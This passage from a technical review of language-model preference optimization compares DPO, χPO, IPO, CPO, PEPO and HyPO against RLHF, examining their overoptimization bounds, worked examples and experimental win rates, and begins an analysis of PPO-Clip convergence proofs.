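| 5 | 99.3% | 22,026 | 490 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 485 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Huang and colleagues consider some exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that also uses numerical ratings of how much better one response is than the other. The method's bound has no exponential factor if the ratings are accurate enough.

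The large coverage coefficients of long responses also weaken the theorem. A policy's coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a KL divergence of 12 from the reference model means a coefficient of at least about 163,000. Huang and colleagues' experiment used 92,900 comparisons, so for a policy at that distance $C^{\pi^*}/n$ exceeds 1, and the bound is vacuous even before its other factors are included. The theorem is therefore informative only about how well the method matches policies near the reference model.

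Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem for the chi-squared penalty in ordinary RLHF, which uses a separate reward model. The theorem doesn't depend on $V_{\max}$ and includes a term for imperfect optimisation, but it needs a smoothed form of the penalty that effectively caps the probability ratio. They report no experiment with this method. They also give an iterative version of χPO for preferences that may be circular. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to corrupted data and to differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result.

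### How the penalty cancels the reward error

The proof treats the learned policy as if it came from a reward model, $\hat r = \beta(z + \log z)$. The steps below leave out constant factors.

1. Minimising the loss makes $\hat r$ accurate on pairs from the reference model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error in its reward gaps on these pairs. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
2. On responses from any other policy $\pi$, the average error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$.
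3. The learned policy maximises $\hat r$ minus the combined penalty, so by this measure it does at least as well as $\pi^*$.
4. The measure may underrate $\pi^*$ by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ plus the penalty on $\pi^*$. It may overrate $\hat\pi$ by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$ minus the penalty on $\hat\pi$.
5. The penalty on $\hat\pi$ grows as $\tfrac{\beta}{2}C^{\hat\pi}$. Whatever the coefficient is, $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}} - \tfrac{\beta}{2}C^{\hat\pi}$ is never more than $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$.

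The last step fails for KL. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.02$, and the learned policy always gives a response with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. The response's coefficient is 10,000, so the reward model may overrate it by as much as 10. The chi-squared penalty on this policy is about 100, which far exceeds the possible error. The KL penalty is only 0.18, which leaves nearly all of the possible error in place. Under the chi-squared penalty, the overestimate minus the penalty is at most 0.25 for any coefficient, and it reaches that maximum at a coefficient of 25.

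### A misleading reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The reference model usually gives either a common response of middling value or a worthless filler. The other two responses are rare, one excellent and one bad, and only comparisons can establish which is which. With $n = 10$ comparisons, each rare response has a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, or 5%, and about 12% of datasets contain neither. Two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and training may select the wrong one. The last two columns below give the resulting policies at $\beta = 0.1$.

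| Response | Reference model | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Excellent | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Filler | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.6% |

For DPO, the bad response has a weight of $0.05 \times e^{10}$, or about 1,101, compared with 74 for the common response and 0.45 for the other two combined. For χPO, each ratio $z$ solves $z + \log z = 10\hat r - 3.18$, where the constant 3.18 makes the probabilities sum to 1. The bad response has a ratio of 5.17, since $5.17 + 1.64$ is about $10 - 3.18$, so its probability is 5.17 times 5%, or 25.9%.

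DPO lowers the average true reward from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.03, while χPO raises it to 0.36. DPO also cuts the probability of the common response from 50% to 6%, even though that response is the better of the two in the data. Several research groups have seen something similar in real DPO runs, where the chosen responses become less likely along with the rejected ones.

The contrast is much smaller when each method uses its best $\beta$. DPO's average reward peaks at about 0.335, near $\beta = 0.55$, and χPO's at about 0.373, near $\beta = 0.14$. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to show that tuning $\beta$ does not solve DPO's problem in general. On this prompt, the common response is only slightly better than the others. A small $\beta$ still leads to the bad response on the original prompt, while a large one keeps the policy from taking advantage of the slightly better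 response on the new prompt. On this family of problems, χPO's shortfall against always giving the common response shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, while DPO's can shrink no faster than $1/\log n$. Starting from 10,000 comparisons, halving the shortfall takes 40,000 at the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate and 100 million at the $1/\log n$ rate.

### The experiment on summaries

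Huang and colleagues then compared the two methods on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. They started from Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model already trained to write such summaries. GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries with those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives average win rates over three training runs, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the data.

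| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

After accounting for sampling error, the best χPO result is no better than the best DPO result. But χPO tolerates long training and weak penalties better than DPO does, and the difference is very large at $\beta = 0.005$. It still overoptimizes, losing 8.5 points between one epoch and four at $\beta = 0.05$, compared with 17.8 for DPO.

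Equal values of $\beta$ also don't mean equal penalties, because χPO applies the coefficient to the chi-squared divergence as well as the KL. The experiment includes no DPO run with $\beta$ above 0.05, which might have held up better over four epochs. The two methods shared a learning rate too, which can favor either one. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas, 2026) found, in a dense search over settings, that DPO's best learning rate varies with model size and that settings don't transfer between datasets.

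The appendix on training details reveals that most of the χPO runs did not use the function in the theorem. Huang and colleagues found that probability ratios could destabilise training, and they replaced $\phi$ with

$$\tilde\phi(z) = \exp\big(\mathrm{clip}_{[-88,\,20]}(\alpha\log z)\big) + \gamma\log z$$

When $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, this is $z + \log z$ apart from the clip. Huang and colleagues tried ¼ and 1 for $\alpha$, and 0.1 and 1 for $\gamma$. They list the final values of $\alpha$ as 1.25 or 2, which fits the text only if the list records $1+\alpha$. If it does, one of the six χPO results (56.1%, at two epochs) comes from the function they analysed, and the other five come from $z^{1/4}$ plus a multiple of $\log z$. They expect their proof to extend to this function with slower rates, but they don't write out the extension.

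The original function is hard to train with because its values can become very large. If each token in a 100-token response becomes 10% more likely, the response's ratio is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. At $\beta = 0.05$ the implied reward is then about 690, whereas the logarithm of the ratio is only 9.5 and its fourth root is 10.8. Viano and colleagues used a chi-squared term to prove a single-policy bound for their own method, but noticed that it "can make the algorithm numerically unstable in practice". They also limited implied reward gaps for the sake of a proof, and adding a penalty to encourage this improved results on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

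The clip also differs from the theorem's. It applies to the log-ratio inside the exponential, and the settings include no clip at $2R_{\max}$, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge they don't know. For χPO, they also searched over $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, two settings that DPO lacks. Choosing the best of four combinations could explain a lead of 56.5 to 55.8, but not one of 51.6 to 0.5.

Finally, the reference model did not generate the data, since the TL;DR comparisons date from 2020 and Pythia from 2023. Pythia-1b was trained on summaries from the same collection, so it may have produced similar ones, but Huang and colleagues don't measure how well the comparisons cover its responses. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but it is good evidence that penalizing large ratios makes DPO less prone to overoptimization.

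### Adding a supervised loss instead

Another way to restrain DPO is to keep training the model to imitate good responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add an ordinary supervised loss to DPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a distribution of responses to imitate, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the new term. Liu and colleagues used the chosen responses in the dataset as $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Meta also included a supervised term of this kind when it trained Llama 3.

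A small example shows how imitating the chosen response can help. Three responses are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and in the only comparison, the best beats the middle one. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the middle response has zero probability, so training may leave half of the probability on the worthless response. Imitating the chosen response moves all of the probability to the best one. Changing $\beta$ would not do this, because it changes only the size of DPO's update for each training pair, not its direction.

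Liu and colleagues tested the method by adding the supervised term to the published training set-ups of two chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. They report that the probability of chosen responses fell less with the added term. The method also beat DPO on prompts like those in the training data and on two standard benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

Their theorem is about a different procedure. For each policy, an adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst, with a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly. The algorithm then chooses the policy with the best worst case. Liu and colleagues proved a single-policy guarantee for this max-min problem, with a general class of reward functions. To obtain a loss that they could run, they reversed the order, so that the adversary picks a reward function first and the policy is chosen in response. The best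 policy for a known reward is given by the exponential formula behind DPO, and substituting that formula gives the combined loss.

The result can depend on whether the policy or the adversary moves first. Suppose there are two responses, and the adversary chooses either (1, 0) or (0, 1) as the reward function. If the policy moves first, its safest choice is to give each response half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. If the adversary moves first, the policy no longer hedges and always gives the response with reward 1. If the adversary may also choose an average of the two functions, both orders give a value of 0.5, because every policy earns 0.5 under (0.5, 0.5). The KL penalty is also needed, because without it every policy, including those that do not hedge, would be an equally good response to (0.5, 0.5).

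This is why the proof requires a condition such as convexity, meaning that the average of any two reward functions in the class is also in the class. Linear reward functions satisfy it. Liu and colleagues also mention the class of all Lipschitz functions, whose slopes stay below a fixed limit. But the average of two neural networks is generally not a network of the same size, so the set of reward functions that one architecture can express is not convex.

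Huang and colleagues' Proposition A.1 shows that the condition matters. It uses the two-prompt version of their example, where the class has only two reward functions. When the data include neither rare response, both functions fit the comparisons equally well. The supervised loss doesn't distinguish them either, because the two corresponding policies are mirror images that give the common response and the filler the same probabilities. Training can therefore end at the same bad policy as DPO, whatever the weight on the supervised loss. With probability at least 6%, the shortfall is at least 1/16 for $\beta$ up to $1/(2\log n)$, and at least $\log 2/(16\log n)$ for larger $\beta$, which is about 0.005 with 10,000 comparisons.

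The counterexample shows that no guarantee can hold for every class of reward functions. It uses a class of two functions, which is as far from convex as a class can be, but the classes that large networks represent may be close enough to convex that the reversal does little harm. Nobody has shown this, so the practical case for the supervised term depends on the experiments.

### When other models wrote the data

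Developers often train on comparisons between responses from models other than the reference model. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. With such data, the χPO penalty is misdirected, because it discourages responses that are rare under the reference model, while the responses with uncertain rewards are those that are rare in the data.

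*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem using an example with three responses, whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. The best response makes up 93% of the data but has a reference probability of only 0.025%. Its coverage coefficient is about 1.1 relative to the data and 4,000 relative to the reference model. At $\beta = 0.001$, the optimal policy under χPO's penalty produces the best response only 12% of the time, even if the average rewards are known exactly. More data cannot fix this, because the error comes from the penalty.

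Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a method that uses disagreement between models to measure uncertainty. It divides the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. To generate text, it puts the policies on a common scale, assigns each response the lowest probability that any policy gives it, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if three policies on this scale give a response probabilities of 60%, 50% and 5%, PEPO uses 5% before rescaling. The policies tend to disagree about responses with little data, so PEPO lowers the probability of those responses without needing to know how the data were generated.

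The proof covers the tabular case, in which the number of prompts $|\mathcal X|$ and responses $|\mathcal A|$ is finite and the method learns about each response separately. With $N$ comparisons, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\, e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\,\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $C^*$ measures coverage by the actual data. This is a single-policy guarantee, and choosing $\beta$ doesn't require knowledge of $C^*$. For language it is vacuous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. The theorem also prescribes the number of policies, which for responses of that length and a 5% chance of failure is about 7,300. Barla and colleagues trained between two and four. Even in a simulated problem with 20 responses, for which the formula gives 32, they got the best results with three.

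The method they ran on language models is simpler than the analysed one in other ways too. The theorem uses a correction to the loss that depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and they replaced it with a constant. They also took the lowest probability token by token instead of for whole responses. The exact procedure, which generates candidates and rejects most of them, took about 80 hours to evaluate on one processor, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-level version. They prove that the token-level version is even more conservative, but their result for it contains an estimation error that they don't bound.

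Their experiments also test χPO at a larger scale. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare the responses with the starting model's on 805 prompts.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

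χPO clearly improved both models, although the reference model had not generated the data. It beat the supervised variant by ten points on Mistral, but the one-point difference on Llama is within the margin of error. Barla and colleagues set $R_{\max}$ to 10, at which the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in χPO's bound is 485 million, so the theorem could not have predicted any of this. The figures come from a single training run per method, and the errors reflect only variation between prompts. They are also for each method's best epoch, so they don't show whether χPO deteriorated later, which is what its theory is about. For the supervised variant, Barla and colleagues imitated rejected responses as well as chosen ones, unlike Liu and colleagues.

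A simpler remedy for overoptimization would be to stop training early. In Barla and colleagues' runs, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply on every starting model, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once $L$ was large enough. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out comparisons was lowest did not select the best model, because that loss was a poor guide to response quality. Developers could instead generate responses at each epoch and have a judge compare them, which is how Barla and colleagues identified the best epochs for their table. That takes more work, and it depends on the judge being right.

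No DPO-like method yet has a single-policy guarantee that covers both general neural networks and data from an unknown source. Barla and colleagues consider this gap the most important open problem. They count the supervised loss among the methods that require a known source, although it uses only sampled responses, not their probabilities. They tested χPO on data from the reference model itself only in the problem with three responses, where it beat DPO, as the theory predicts.

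## Is DPO equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback outside the proof?

DPO and RLHF share a best policy when the conditions of the proof hold. Outside those conditions they can produce quite different models. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO as an algorithm that "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". Their proof shows that the two objectives have the same optimum, which leaves open what each method learns from a limited set of comparisons. The equivalence is usually taken to need four things:

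- Training finds the exact optimum of each objective.
- The class of reward models contains the true reward, and the class of policies contains the best policy for it.
- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The comparisons cover every response that either method might come to favor.

DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback can agree even when the Bradley-Terry assumption is false. If the classes of reward models and policies are both flexible enough, the two methods fit the same function to the same comparisons, whether or not that function is right. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optima coincide more generally than under a perfect Bradley-Terry fit. But when the assumption is false, the shared answer no longer reliably reflects what people prefer. Suppose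 that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If the data cover the three pairs equally, the fitted rewards are all equal. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the fitted reward of A is about 1.4 higher than that of B. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO still has a unique optimum for such preferences, but that it depends on how the pairs were sampled and generally has no formula.

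### Responses outside the data

In the earlier example, A is better than B by 1, the reference model produces each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy produces A 73.1% of the time and B 26.9%. Suppose there is also a response C that the reference model never produces, so no comparison includes it. A policy that produces A 7.3%, B 2.7% and C 90% of the time has the same odds of A against B, and therefore the same DPO loss, but its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

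Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even if DPO learns the level of each reward, not only the differences. They assume that the reward implied by the policy has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. If $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy in their construction still produces C 9.5% of the time. They argue that the usual claim of equivalence needs the implied reward to be right for every response, which no supervised learning method can guarantee.

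RLHF controls the divergence because it measures the penalty on responses that the current policy generates. If the learned reward stays between $-R'$ and $R'$, the best policy for it satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The limit holds because the reference model has no penalty and a reward of at least $-R'$, while no policy can have a reward above $R'$. A policy with a penalty above $2R'$ would therefore do worse than the reference model. Real language models give every text some probability, so the divergence in the example would be large instead of infinite. If the reference probability of C is $2^{-100}$, the DPO policy above has a KL divergence of about 62, while the limit for RLHF with $R' = 1$ is 2.

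This result depends largely on the bound on the reward. Song and colleagues point out that without it, a reward model could score C so highly that RLHF would fail as well. They consider the bound realistic because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards. Their guarantee for RLHF can also be weak, since a KL limit of 20 still allows a policy to give a response half the time when the reference policy gives it about $e^{40}$ times less often.

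They tested the explanation by adding an online KL penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), learns from the stored comparisons but also samples unlabelled responses from the current policy to estimate the penalty. GPT-4 judged the TL;DR summaries, and the table gives the results with standard deviations over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
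|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

HyPO's penalty reduced the KL divergence, as the theory predicts, and the summaries improved. However, the analysis covers a procedure that discards every policy beyond the KL limit before training starts. That is impossible with a neural network, so HyPO uses a penalty with a tuned weight instead. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that coverage may not explain all of PPO's advantage, and that a separate reward model may generalise better.

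When DPO shifts probability away from the responses in its training data, that probability doesn't always go to bad responses. Song and colleagues show that, in a model with linear rewards, DPO can lower the probability of every response in the data while raising that of a better response outside it. This result depends on the features that the responses share. χPO, the variant of DPO that Huang and colleagues proposed, discourages shifts to responses outside the data, whether those responses are good or bad.

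### When the model class is too small

In practice the reward model and the policy often differ in size. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study what happens with unlimited data when either the class of reward models or the class of policies is too limited. They score a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

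| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Both methods find it | DPO finds it, RLHF may not |
| Policy class does not | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not | Either can do better |

A variation on the earlier two-prompt example shows why DPO can miss the best policy in its class. Response A is better by 4 on one prompt and worse by 1 on the other, the reference model gives each response half the time, and $\beta = 1$. If the policy has to ignore the prompt, RLHF averages the reward gaps to get 1.5 and chooses A 81.8% of the time. DPO averages how often people choose A, which is 98.2% on one prompt and 26.9% on the other, so with equal data on both it chooses A 62.6% of the time. Its score is 1.41, compared with 1.51 for RLHF. DPO undervalues the large gap because people already choose A almost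 every time on that prompt, so a larger gap barely raises the average.

Online DPO, which collects fresh comparisons from the current policy, does not always close this gap, but it can help when the reward and policy classes are both too small. If DPO's policies imply exactly the rewards that the reward model can express, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO beats both.

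They also argue that a policy must learn a harder function than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy that generates one token at a time must account for how the reference model would continue. Suppose a first token leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability under the reference model, and $\beta = 0.1$. The value the policy needs for this token is $0.1\log\frac{e^{10}+1}{2}$, or 0.93. This value would change with the reference model's continuations even if the reward function stayed the same.

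The sparse-reward construction turns this into a difference in the amount of data needed. A response has two tokens. The first has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. A reward model can take advantage of the irrelevant features having zero weight. DPO can't, because the value of the likely second token depends on all the features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in reward gaps is of the order of

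$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for reward learning}, \qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, reward learning needs about 14 times less data, ignoring constants. But achieving that rate requires an estimator that finds the best set of $k$ features, and there are about $10^{23}$ possible sets of 10. Shi and colleagues also analyse an estimator that is practical to compute, but its error bound is weaker, at $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. Their proof that DPO can do no better than $d/n$ requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$, or a million here. At that size, the practical estimator's bound is 0.008 and DPO's rate is 0.001, so reward learning has a proved advantage only with the impractical estimator. The theorem also assumes that the second token's weights are known, and it doesn't directly extend to three or more tokens.

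The experiments still agree with the broad predictions. Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with a weak policy and a perfect reward model, and online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a full policy. When both were weak, RLHF again did worse than online DPO. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model predicted preferences better than the reward implied by a DPO model of the same size, especially with little data. That test used ordinary training, so it supports the conclusion about data but does not show that sparsity is the cause.

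Shi and colleagues cite larger studies by other groups as further support. These include some in which RLHF won with a good reward model, and the original DPO paper, in which DPO beat PPO with a weak reward model. The theory explains these results only after the fact, because it allows either method to win when neither the reward model class nor the policy class is adequate, as is likely with real preferences.

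### A reference model that prefers the wrong response

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if a further condition holds: the best RLHF policy must make the preferred response in every pair more likely than the rejected one. The KL penalty can prevent this when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. In the first section's table, for example, one reference model gave the better response 1% of the time, and the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gave it only 2.7% of the time.

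That example contradicts the "only if" part of the theorem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better response in 73.1% of comparisons and the worse one in the other 26.9%. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) counts both outcomes in the DPO loss for unlimited data. The loss is then lowest when the policy multiplies the reference odds by $e$, which gives 2.7%, the same as in RLHF. The proof in *Conditional Equivalence* relies on a slight increase in the probability of the preferred response, which lowers the loss on the comparisons that response won. The proof omits the comparisons that response lost, where the loss rises. The same argument would rule out equivalence even when the proposed condition holds.

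The paper identifies a real limitation of DPO, but RLHF shares it. A policy can score better than the reference model on either objective and still usually give the worse response. The paper reports that its condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and $\beta = 0.1$. This figure mostly measures how often the reference model assigns the rejected response a higher probability, because the average reward gap in the calculation is only 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, that gap would mean that people choose the better response 50.5% of the time. Longer texts also tend to have lower probabilities, so the figure partly reflects which response is longer.

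The proposed repair, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a reward for making chosen responses more likely than rejected ones. This changes the RLHF objective, and the resulting loss subtracts a margin $m$ from the DPO comparison:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log q_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log q_\theta(y_l) - m\big), \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

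In the exact derivation, the margin uses the best policy's probabilities, and CPO substitutes the reference model's. A theorem shows that the optimum ranks every pair in the data correctly if $\gamma$ is large enough, but choosing such a $\gamma$ requires knowing the true reward gaps. The theorem also assumes that every label is correct, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model more than a quarter of the labels are wrong when the reward gap is 1.

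The margin is hard to interpret for real text. If two 100-token responses each have a reference probability of $2^{-100}$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, the value used in the main experiments, the margin $m$ is about $6 \times 10^{29}$. A margin that large would make the reference model and the exact value of $\gamma$ irrelevant. But win rates varied with $\gamma$, so the experiments probably used probabilities on another scale, such as an average per token.

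CPO did well, particularly with a poor reference model. With the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, against 28.9% for DPO, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO won 25.2% and DPO won 24.6%. The researchers then damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the dataset, and trained on the rest. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for length.

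| Share of data used to damage the reference model | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

According to the paper, DPO's updates shrink too early. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is 47 higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one, a gap of about one standard deviation in these data. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight that DPO gives the pair falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.009 by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability. During training, the share of pairs that had improved but were still in the wrong order fell quickly with CPO, while many pairs remained in that state with DPO. The experiment supports the paper's explanation and is a good reason to consider a margin when the reference model is poor. It doesn't show that CPO restores the equivalence, because CPO has a different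 objective from ordinary RLHF.

A stricter variant, E-CPOC, has a theorem described as an equivalence to constrained RLHF. The theorem guarantees that E-CPOC favors each chosen response at least as strongly as constrained RLHF would, so E-CPOC may favor the response more strongly. The researchers did not test this variant.

### Unanimous choices and the squared loss

DPO and RLHF also differ when the same response wins every comparison of a pair. No finite gap then minimises DPO's loss, just as in reward estimation, so, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out, the policy that minimises it never gives the losing response, however large $\beta$ is.

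They observe that developers using RLHF regularize the reward model or leave it underfitted, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. For example, if the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, the reward gap is 5 and $\beta = 1$, RLHF still gives the worse response 0.7% of the time. DPO has no separate reward model to limit the policy in this way, so the result depends on when training stops.

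Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the probability that a response wins a comparison, minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. Under Bradley-Terry, RLHF in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. The IPO loss is

$$\Big(\log q_\theta(y_w) - \log q_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

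The squared loss penalizes a gap in log-ratios above $1/(2\tau)$ as well as one below it. The table shows the gap at which each loss is lowest for a single pair.

| Share of people who choose A | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 99.99% | 92.1 | 5.0 |
| 100% | No finite value | 5.0 |

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, because IPO's target is fixed, a policy can have zero loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly if the reference model favors the rejected response by more than $1/(2\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.1$ that threshold is 5, which is small beside the standard deviation of 47 in the Llama-3 data. IPO also doesn't solve the coverage problem. Its loss controls the odds within a pair but not how far each response moves from its reference probability, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference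 Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes. Song and colleagues prove that IPO, like DPO, can end up infinitely far from the reference model. The theorem that IPO has a unique optimum avoids this by assuming that the data, the reference model and the policy all cover the same responses.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small problems with a few possible responses. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) compared the losses on the TL;DR summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, both with and without dividing by the reference probabilities. Their theorem limits how far the learned policy can be from an ideal one, and this bound gets worse as the loss becomes flatter. The logistic loss that DPO uses flattens as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses grows, while the squared loss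 is equally curved everywhere.

| Loss | Reference normalisation | Average gap at the end of training | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Yes | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | No | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared (IPO) | Yes | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | No | 4.9 | 2.0 |

A gap of 73 means training changed the odds within a pair by a factor of about $10^{32}$, compared with about 110 for a gap of 4.7. With the logistic loss, summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then became drastically worse, as judged by Gemini 1.0 Ultra. With the squared loss, they improved at a similar rate and stayed good. This confirms the prediction about runaway ratios, although stopping at 2,000 steps would have avoided the drop in quality.

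Dropping the reference normalisation made the squared-loss summaries slightly but consistently worse. With the logistic loss, dropping it made the summaries slightly better early on but clearly worse after about 5,000 steps, by which time both versions were poor. The theory is less specific about this effect because the reference probabilities don't appear in the bound. They affect only which ideal policy the bound refers to and whether the policy class contains it.

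Neither finding carried over to the chat experiments in *Conditional Equivalence*, where IPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.4%, below DPO's 25.1%. SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over a response's length, reached 25.9%. The squared loss limits the ratios as the theory predicts, but that doesn't guarantee better responses.

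## Do the convergence proofs for PPO describe PPO as it is run?

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, by Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind χPO), gives the first proof of a convergence rate for PPO's clipped objective, but the proof describes a method substantially different from PPO as it is run. The abstract of an early version, *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021), described the result as a convergence rate "of PPO-Clip". The later abstract uses the more accurate phrase "a PPO-Clip variant".

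### Two steps in place of one

Ordinary PPO takes gradient steps on the weights of a network. This is hard to analyse, because clipping leaves no simple formula for the new policy, and errors in the estimated advantages affect which actions are clipped. Neural PPO-Clip, the method in the theorem, separates the search for a better policy from the training of the network. Each round has three steps:

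1. The current policy generates samples, and one network learns from them to estimate the value of every action in each situation. An action's advantage $A$ is its value minus the policy's average.
2. For each sampled situation, the algorithm changes the list of action probabilities directly, using a method called mirror descent. It multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta A}$, rescales the list to sum to 1, and repeats this up to $K$ times. Once an action's probability has moved past the clipping limit in the direction of its advantage, the action's factor becomes 1.
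3. A second network learns by regression to reproduce the resulting probabilities.

Suppose two actions have values 1 and 0 and the policy chooses each half the time, so their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, five repetitions of the update raise the better action's probability to 52.5%, 55.0%, 57.4%, 59.9% and 62.2%. With a clipping range of 0.2, updates stop once the probability passes 60%, so the fifth repetition is the last one that has any effect.

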